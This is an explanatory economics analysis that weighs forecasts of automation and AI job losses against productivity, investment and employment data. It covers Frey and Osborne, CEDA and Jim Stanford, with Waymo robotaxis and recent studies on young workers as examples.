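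Data centres account for most of this. CEDA found that investment in 2025–26 also rose by 15 per cent in transport, 14 per cent in health care and 12 per cent in retail, but those increases were much smaller in dollar terms. Almost all the growth outside mining came from information and telecommunications, where investment nearly doubled.

### When displaced workers find other jobs

Stanford says that if machines were replacing labour, productivity growth would have to accelerate "by definition". This is true of a company that makes the same output with fewer people, but not necessarily of a whole economy, because the people who leave may find other work and count towards average productivity again.

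Take the 100 workers once more. Machines and 53 people now produce the original 100 units, and the other 47 people all find new jobs. If each is as productive as before, they add 47 units. The economy then produces 147 units with 100 workers, so output per worker is up 47 per cent instead of 89. If their new jobs are only half as productive, they add 23.5 units. In general, if machines displace a share $d$ of workers, and all of them find jobs at a fraction $r$ of their old productivity, then

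$$\text{rise in output per worker} = r \times d$$

| What happens to the displaced 47 per cent | Total rise in productivity | Per year over ten years | Per year over twenty years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None of them find work | 89% | 6.6% | 3.2% |
| All find work at their old productivity | 47% | 3.9% | 1.9% |
| All find work at half their old productivity | 23.5% | 2.1% | 1.1% |

Treasury reports the same 1.1 per cent annual productivity growth for the 2010s, the weakest decade in sixty years. On this arithmetic, machines could have been pushing nearly a quarter of the workforce into worse jobs during that decade, provided that nothing else was raising productivity.

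This is awkward for Stanford because he says in the slides that surplus workers do end up in "very menial unproductive jobs". In the 2020 report, he counts 526,000 new jobs between 2014 and 2019 in private industries that do little research, such as hospitality and construction, compared with 236,000 in industries that do more. He presents this as evidence that automation isn't transforming work. But the count might look much the same if automation were moving people out of offices and factories and into cafes.

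A good part of the test still holds on the recent data. If machines had been displacing 47 per cent of workers at an even pace over twenty years, they would have displaced about 28 per cent in the twelve years to June 2026. Productivity rose 3.6 per cent in that time. For both to be true, the displaced workers' new jobs would have to be only about an eighth as productive as their old ones, even if nothing else had raised productivity. It's hard to see why employers would pay a legal wage for such unproductive work.

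Something else could have been holding productivity down, but its effect would have to be large. One known factor is the movement of workers into services, which Treasury estimates has reduced productivity growth by about 0.14 percentage points a year over three decades. At that rate, it would have lowered productivity by less than 2 per cent over the twelve years.

By Stanford's count, 44 per cent of the net new jobs between 2014 and 2019 were in health care, education and public administration, which the statistics bureau classes as the non-market sector. If machines had pushed large numbers of people out of private industry and into these services, productivity in the market sector should have jumped, because the displaced workers would no longer be part of its average. Robson's figures show a rise of only 7.5 per cent in twelve years. This comparison does not account for people who moved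 from an office to a restaurant, since both are in the market sector.

The productivity data are therefore good evidence against a large and steady replacement of workers since 2014, but much weaker evidence about the next ten years. Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" runs to 2033, and the change need not come at an even pace. Treasury points out that steam engines, electric motors and personal computers all took a long time to raise productivity, because businesses first had to reorganise around them. It expects a delay with AI too, though probably a shorter one.

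### The mining boom and rented software

Displacement can be missed in the productivity figures if displaced workers move into new jobs. But machinery per worker should still rise, even if every displaced worker found another job at once. Stanford's investment evidence is therefore an important second test, though it has its own problems.

Stanford's starting points fall around the top of a mining boom. Companies invested heavily in mines and gas plants from the early 2000s, and total business investment peaked in 2012. Investment was bound to drop when they finished building. Capital per worker could then fall even if no office or factory had changed its plans, because the stock of mining equipment stopped growing while employment elsewhere kept rising. Stanford acknowledges much of this, attributing the fall in total investment to the completion of resource projects and lower commodity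 prices, as well as to the failure of other industries to invest more. The Canadian comparison with 2014 needs the same caution, because Canada is also a large resource producer and oil prices collapsed that year.

But the end of the boom doesn't fully explain the fall in investment. In Stanford's data, machinery investment dropped sharply after the 2008 financial crisis, several years before total investment peaked. The Reserve Bank of Australia (2023) found that investment outside mining stayed low even though interest rates had fallen and the end of the boom had probably freed up capital for other industries.

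Treasury has other explanations for the long decline in non-mining investment, including the shift from farming and manufacturing to services, which need less equipment. Electronics have also become cheaper. A firm that buys the same number of computers at half the price invests less but has no less technology. Falling prices therefore lower Stanford's figures for investment as a share of GDP, but they should matter less for his figures on machinery per worker, which he adjusts for inflation.

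The more serious problem for the future is that businesses can rent technology instead of buying it. In the Senate submission, Stanford wrote that most new technology "must be physically embodied in new machinery, equipment, and software". That holds for a robot or a driverless truck, but Treasury notes that most firms can buy AI as a service. Suppose an accounting firm replaces five bookkeepers with an online subscription. The subscription is a running cost, so the firm has invested nothing and owns no new machinery. The servers belong to another company and may be in another country, in which case they don't count towards Australia's capital stock.

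The investment boom of 2025 and 2026 doesn't show that the mass replacement of workers has begun, just as the slump before it didn't show that office jobs were safe from software. The statistics bureau records the data centre equipment under information media and telecommunications, whichever industries end up using it, so a few very expensive buildings could quickly raise Australia's machinery per worker without any employer having replaced anyone.

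Productivity is a better measure than investment. If the accounting firm does the same work without the five bookkeepers, and the subscription costs less than their labour was worth, its output per hour rises however it pays for the software. The absence of a surge in output per hour is therefore stronger evidence than the investment figures.

### Why Stanford wants more automation

Stanford doesn't find any of this reassuring. The full title of his 2020 report adds "(And why that's a bad thing…)", and he ends the report by calling for more investment in robots.

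His main reason is wages. Real wages in Australia doubled between 1950 and the 1980s, while productivity grew about 2 per cent a year. He regards productivity growth as necessary for rising wages but not sufficient, because workers also need enough bargaining power to claim a share. When output per worker stops growing, one group can gain only at another's expense, so he expects more conflict over how income is divided. Slow automation also means giving up safer jobs and shorter working hours.

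Germany, Japan and Korea use many more robots than Australia, and Stanford says they have had lower unemployment and faster wage growth. Australian manufacturing has lost about 200,000 jobs since 2000 with very little automation. He suggests that some of those jobs were lost because factories failed to modernise and couldn't compete abroad. The comparison shows that a country can have many robots without mass unemployment, but not that the robots improved the job market, since employers also have more reason to automate when workers are scarce and expensive.

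Stanford similarly argues that weaker labour standards have let Australian employers make money from low-productivity, insecure jobs, and that cheap labour may have discouraged them from buying better equipment. If so, low pay is partly a cause of slow automation as well as a result of it, and higher minimum standards would push employers to invest.

Official economists share much of his diagnosis. The Productivity Commission blames the stagnation on a lack of growth since the mid-2010s in the capital available to each worker, or "capital deepening", according to AAP's *National economy still stuck in productivity malaise*. They differ more from him on causes and remedies. Treasury stresses weaker competition between firms and the high returns that company boards demand before investing. Robson wants the government to reduce the cost of regulation. Stanford thinks business lobbyists who blame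 red tape, taxes and unions for poor productivity "should look in the mirror".

Stanford would rather tie tax breaks to purchases of equipment than cut company tax across the board. He also wants governments to invest directly in research and new industries, and to rebuild manufacturing, which does more research relative to its size than any other Australian industry. He wants workers to have advance notice of new technology and the right to bargain over how employers use it. He accepts that without this, faster automation could do real damage to the people whose jobs it changes.

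## How the forecasts have held up

Frey and Osborne's timeframe of "perhaps a decade or two", written in 2013, points to some time between 2023 and 2033. CEDA's timeframe of 10 to 15 years, counted from June 2015, points to between 2025 and 2030. Both periods have begun but not ended, so any verdict is provisional.

How well the forecasts have held up also depends on which claim is being judged. As an estimate of technical feasibility, the 47 per cent figure would be wrong if machines still couldn't do much of the high-risk work in 2033, but employment figures don't measure that. CEDA's press release is easier to test because it said the jobs would be gone. If it meant a net loss, total employment would have to collapse for the claim to be right. Even if it allowed for new jobs elsewhere, the high-risk occupations would have to shrink a lot.

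In 2018, Osborne and Frey compared their study to a 1960 essay in which Herbert Simon predicted that computers would take over routine jobs. Economists at MIT later showed that such jobs had disappeared since 1980. Simon had given no timeline, Osborne and Frey wrote, and "neither did we". That's a fair defence of the general direction of their estimate, but without a timeline, no one can test whether the estimate was right about timing.

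### Total employment

Australia had 11.64 million jobs in November 2014 and passed 14 million in 2023. It would have to lose more than seven million jobs by 2030 to end up with five million fewer than in 2014.

American payrolls grew from about 136 million jobs in 2013 to about 158 million at the end of 2025, but growth has nearly stopped. In *AI could cause a Jobs Armageddon. We can't let it happen*, McNerney (2026) reports that the United States added only 181,000 jobs in 2025, after 1.46 million in 2024, and lost 92,000 in February 2026. Despite his worries about AI, McNerney, a California state senator, notes that many economists partly blame tariffs, immigration policy and high interest rates.

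Populations grow, so a rising total number of jobs could hide a lot of displacement. A better test is whether the occupations with high automation risk scores did worse than the others.

### The scores against actual jobs

Coelli and Borland ran this test for the United States. They calculated how much employment changed between 2013 and 2018 in 701 of the 702 occupations, then checked whether Frey and Osborne's scores helped explain the differences. They gave larger occupations more weight.

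| Comparison | Difference in job growth, 2013–18 | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk occupations against all others | −3.5 percentage points | 0.15 |
| A probability of 1 against a probability of 0 | −6.6 points | 0.006 |
| The same, after allowing for routine and manual work | −2.7 points | 0.35 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the scores were unrelated to job growth. High-risk occupations still grew by about 7.4 per cent in five years, compared with 10.9 per cent for other occupations.

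The second row is the best result for Frey and Osborne, because it covers the full range of scores and shows a clear relationship in the expected direction. Most of that relationship disappears in the third row, where Coelli and Borland allowed for the categories economists had long used, which sort occupations by whether the work is routine and whether it is mainly mental or manual. With those categories included, the scores added almost nothing. Routine mental work, such as office support and sales, grew by only about 1 per cent, while the other three groups grew by 11 or 12 per cent. Frey and Osborne had put 81 per cent of routine mental workers at high risk, so their high-risk group largely overlapped with this older category.

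This counts against the Oxford study's claim that the older categories were inadequate for the newer technologies. It is much weaker evidence about whether automation was feasible, because the five years ended before even the short end of the forecast horizon, and employment would have looked much the same if the machines had worked perfectly and nobody had installed them. Coelli and Borland accept that the scores weren't meant to predict actual job changes and ask only whether they have any explanatory power. On their own, the scores explained 2.4 per cent of the variation in job growth.

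The scores did worse in Australia. *The time-less threat of automation* compares five automation measures, including Frey and Osborne's, with changes in employment between the 2011, 2016 and 2021 censuses. It covers manufacturing, finance, public services, retail and wholesale, and a group combining IT with professional services. Frey and Osborne's score had no statistically significant association with employment in any of these industries. Three of the other measures did in some industries, but often in the wrong direction, with employment growing in the occupations rated more automatable. The study had no data on which workplaces had automated, so it can't show whether automation didn't happen or happened without job losses. Its data also end four years before CEDA's forecast window begins.

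### Care aides, factory workers and waiters

The most striking forecasting error concerns personal care aides, who help elderly and disabled people with everyday tasks. Frey and Osborne put them at high risk of automation, but Coelli and Borland report that their number rose from 1.14 million in 2013 to over 2 million in 2018.

Australian factory workers lost jobs, as the forecasts suggested they might, but robots probably didn't cause all the losses. Manufacturing lost 185,000 jobs between 2011 and 2021, a fifth of the total, including process workers and plant operators in routine manual jobs. The number of robots in the industry rose from 853 to 2,237 by 2018. If those extra robots had caused all the losses, each one would have replaced more than 130 people. Stanford estimates that there were about 7,000 robots nationally, but even that many would have had to replace 26 people each. The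 closure of the Ford, Toyota and Holden car plants in 2016 and 2017 is a more obvious cause of some of the decline.

Eatsa, the waiterless chain that Osborne and Frey used as an example, closed its last restaurants in 2019, even though its technology had worked well enough to serve lunch. This is only a small piece of evidence, since restaurants fail for many reasons, but it illustrates Stanford's distinction better than most of his own examples.

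### Driverless taxis

The Oxford panel also labelled taxi drivers as automatable, and that feasibility estimate has held up well. By September 2026, Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was carrying paying passengers without a driver in 14 American cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo doesn't publish the size of its fleet in each city, but Bloomberg's estimates add up to at least 3,600 cars, more than 1,200 of them in the San Francisco region (reproduced in Herger 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*).

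California's regulator publishes better data. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, 50 per cent more than a year earlier. But nearly half of the miles driven between July and September were without a passenger, and Waymo's remote staff had to help a car about four times for every hundred rides. Waymo had also stopped using freeways for more than two months, until the end of July.

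In January 2018, Stanford told the Australian Senate inquiry that driverless vehicles would not be in wide use "for many years", except in "limited controlled environments". Nearly nine years later, he is still right about wide use. Waymo operates only inside fixed zones, although they are growing quickly. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes an expansion that took a single week in October. But Stanford's exception now covers much more than it seemed to, because Waymo's zones include Los Angeles streets, where nobody controls what happens.

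"Many years" is also too vague to test properly. His three scenarios with Grudnoff are more useful because they imply dates, about 2028 for faster change and about 2033 for steady change. Waymo's level 4 taxis in America can't confirm either date, because the scenarios covered all road transport in Australia. But the taxis do make the deferred scenario look less likely, and Stanford's near-certainty in 2020 that the shift would be slow look overconfident.

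The effect on jobs is still small. Waymo's rides in California equal the work of about 5,100 full-time drivers, assuming that a human driver completes two trips an hour for 35 hours a week, which is a rough guess. Waymo has probably displaced fewer drivers than that, because some of those trips wouldn't have happened without it.

### From computerisation to AI exposure

Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, researchers have mostly stopped estimating the probability of computerisation and now estimate "AI exposure", the share of a job's tasks that current AI could do or help with. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, has published such an index for more than 400 occupations. Data entry clerks are the most exposed, since AI can do or improve 70 per cent of their tasks. Bricklayers and dental assistants count as not exposed.

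Economists Janine Dixon and James Lennox applied the index to Australia in 2025. In The New Daily's *These jobs will thrive, but others may vanish*, they wrote that the index indicates 32 per cent of Australian jobs "could be done by AI".

The index corrects two faults of the older method. It scores tasks, so an occupation can be partly exposed, and it covers AI helping workers as well as replacing them. But Dixon and Lennox's sentence undoes some of this, because if AI can do or improve at most 70 per cent of the tasks in any occupation, the 32 per cent can't be a count of whole jobs that AI could take over. The method also assumes that people with the same job title do the same work in every country, as CEDA's did when it applied American ratings to Australia.

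Dixon and Lennox are much more careful about what the 32 per cent figure implies. They say it doesn't mean that 32 per cent of people will lose their jobs overnight, and that much of the impact is probably years away. They also used an economic model to compare Australia up to 2050 with and without AI. Total employment hardly differed, but some occupations were much larger or smaller with AI. Unemployment was higher than normal during the transition, and profits grew faster than wages. Models of this kind usually assume, like the optimists Stanford describes, that unemployment eventually returns to normal, so the finding about total employment partly reflects that assumption.

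Counting only jobs that could be fully or mostly automated gives a much smaller number. Danielle Wood, who chairs the Productivity Commission, cited a figure of about 4 per cent from the government agency Jobs and Skills Australia. MacroBusiness' *Productivity Commission Wrong on AI Jobs Impact* (2026) argues that this figure greatly understates the threat. The published figures for Australia now include 4, 9, 32, 40 and 44 per cent, and much of the difference comes from what the researchers decided to count.

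The newer measures can also differ on which workers are most exposed. Frey and Osborne's risk scores generally increase from managers to labourers, but one of the AI measures in *The time-less threat of automation* rates managers and professionals as more exposed than labourers. A government that had used the 2013 scores to decide whom to retrain could have moved people into jobs that this measure rates as more exposed than the ones they left.

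### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence of job losses so far concerns people at the start of their careers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, economists at Stanford University, used American payroll records to compare age groups within occupations. In the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, employment fell by 6 per cent among workers aged 22 to 25 between late 2022 and July 2025, while it rose by 6 to 9 per cent among older workers. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, called this arguably the strongest study of early-career workers to date in his 2026 testimony to the US Senate, *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*.

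Two findings support the idea that AI is responsible. Entry-level employment fell where people mainly use AI to automate work, but not where they mostly use it to assist them. The decline also remained after the economists allowed for anything that affected a whole firm at a particular time, so it can't be explained by, for example, a software company cutting staff across the board because interest rates have risen.

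But this doesn't account for differences between occupations within the same firm. Economist Jed Kolko points out that exposed occupations may also be the ones where employers hired too many people during the pandemic, or the ones that suit remote work. Rinehart thinks AI has made it so easy to apply for jobs that employers struggle to tell who is serious, which hurts applicants without a track record or contacts. If so, AI would be harming young workers by making it harder for them to get hired, rather than by doing their jobs.

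Other studies find little or nothing:

- In Denmark, economists surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations in 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to employment records. Chatbots had no measurable effect on pay or employment in any of the occupations. They saved users an average of 2.8 per cent of their time.
- A 2026 study of more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States found that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4 per cent without reducing the number of staff.
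- Ryan Nunn of the Budget Lab at Yale University examined the data behind the monthly American employment reports and found "no strong evidence of impacts as of yet". Earlier work from the Budget Lab had found no unusual increase in people changing occupations.

These results don't necessarily contradict the payroll study. If employers respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners, nobody loses a job or has to change occupation, so the effect wouldn't appear in a count of people moving between occupations. Young workers in exposed jobs are also a small part of the workforce. And the Danish surveys are old, given how much the technology has changed since 2024.

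In August 2026, Brynjolfsson said there was "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction", though he still expected AI to affect entry-level jobs, according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026). Google's chief economist, Fabien Curto Millet, disputes even the claim about young workers, The Logic reports. Free (2026) reads the American data more pessimistically, arguing in *Employment data shows the early signs of AI job disruption* that AI is already reshaping work in the United States and that Australia may soon follow.

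The Australian evidence is thinner and consists largely of company announcements. In *Is the AI job apocalypse finally here?* (November 2026), the economist John Quiggin looks at large job cuts at the bank NAB, the airline Qantas, and the software companies Canva and Atlassian. He notes that NAB denied that AI was a factor and has announced mass sackings in most years since 2010 without its total staff numbers changing. Qantas did mention AI, but it was sending 850 jobs to India, which Quiggin considers ordinary outsourcing. He may be right, but a company's stated reason for cutting jobs isn't reliable evidence that AI was or wasn't the cause.

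### Stanford on generative AI

In his December 2025 *Toronto Star* column, *Your Job is at Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Jim Stanford calls the fear of losing jobs to AI "largely misplaced" and says that AI is "without doubt" creating more jobs than it is destroying. He argues that the real danger is in the stock market, where investors have pushed AI companies to unprecedented valuations. When the bubble bursts, he says, it will cause a recession and large job losses in the United States, some of which will spread to Canada.

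This fits the evidence so far on total employment. But Stanford gives no figures for the jobs that AI has created or destroyed, and the studies above don't justify "without doubt". He also doesn't mention the payroll study of young workers, which had come out a few months earlier.

The larger problem is that his argument has changed. In 2018 he accepted that machine learning could handle non-routine tasks requiring judgement, but argued that employers would be slow to install it. In the column he says that "few algorithms can do tasks actually performed by humans". This is wrong. Algorithms were already driving taxis in several American cities, and Rinehart describes a study of 5,179 customer support agents in which an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14 per cent. The new claim gets weaker as the technology improves, and Stanford didn't need it, because his earlier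 argument about slow adoption holds however capable the technology is.

In his 2018 Senate submission, Stanford also wrote that slow adoption gives workers, employers and governments time to prepare, provided they use it. His 2025 column omits this practical point. In July 2026 more than 200 economists called for urgent policies to prepare the workforce for AI, a position closer to Stanford's submission than to his column. "We cannot improvise our strategy and institutions in the middle of the transformation", they wrote (quoted in Human Resources Director, *More than 200 economists call for urgent AI workforce policies*, 2026).
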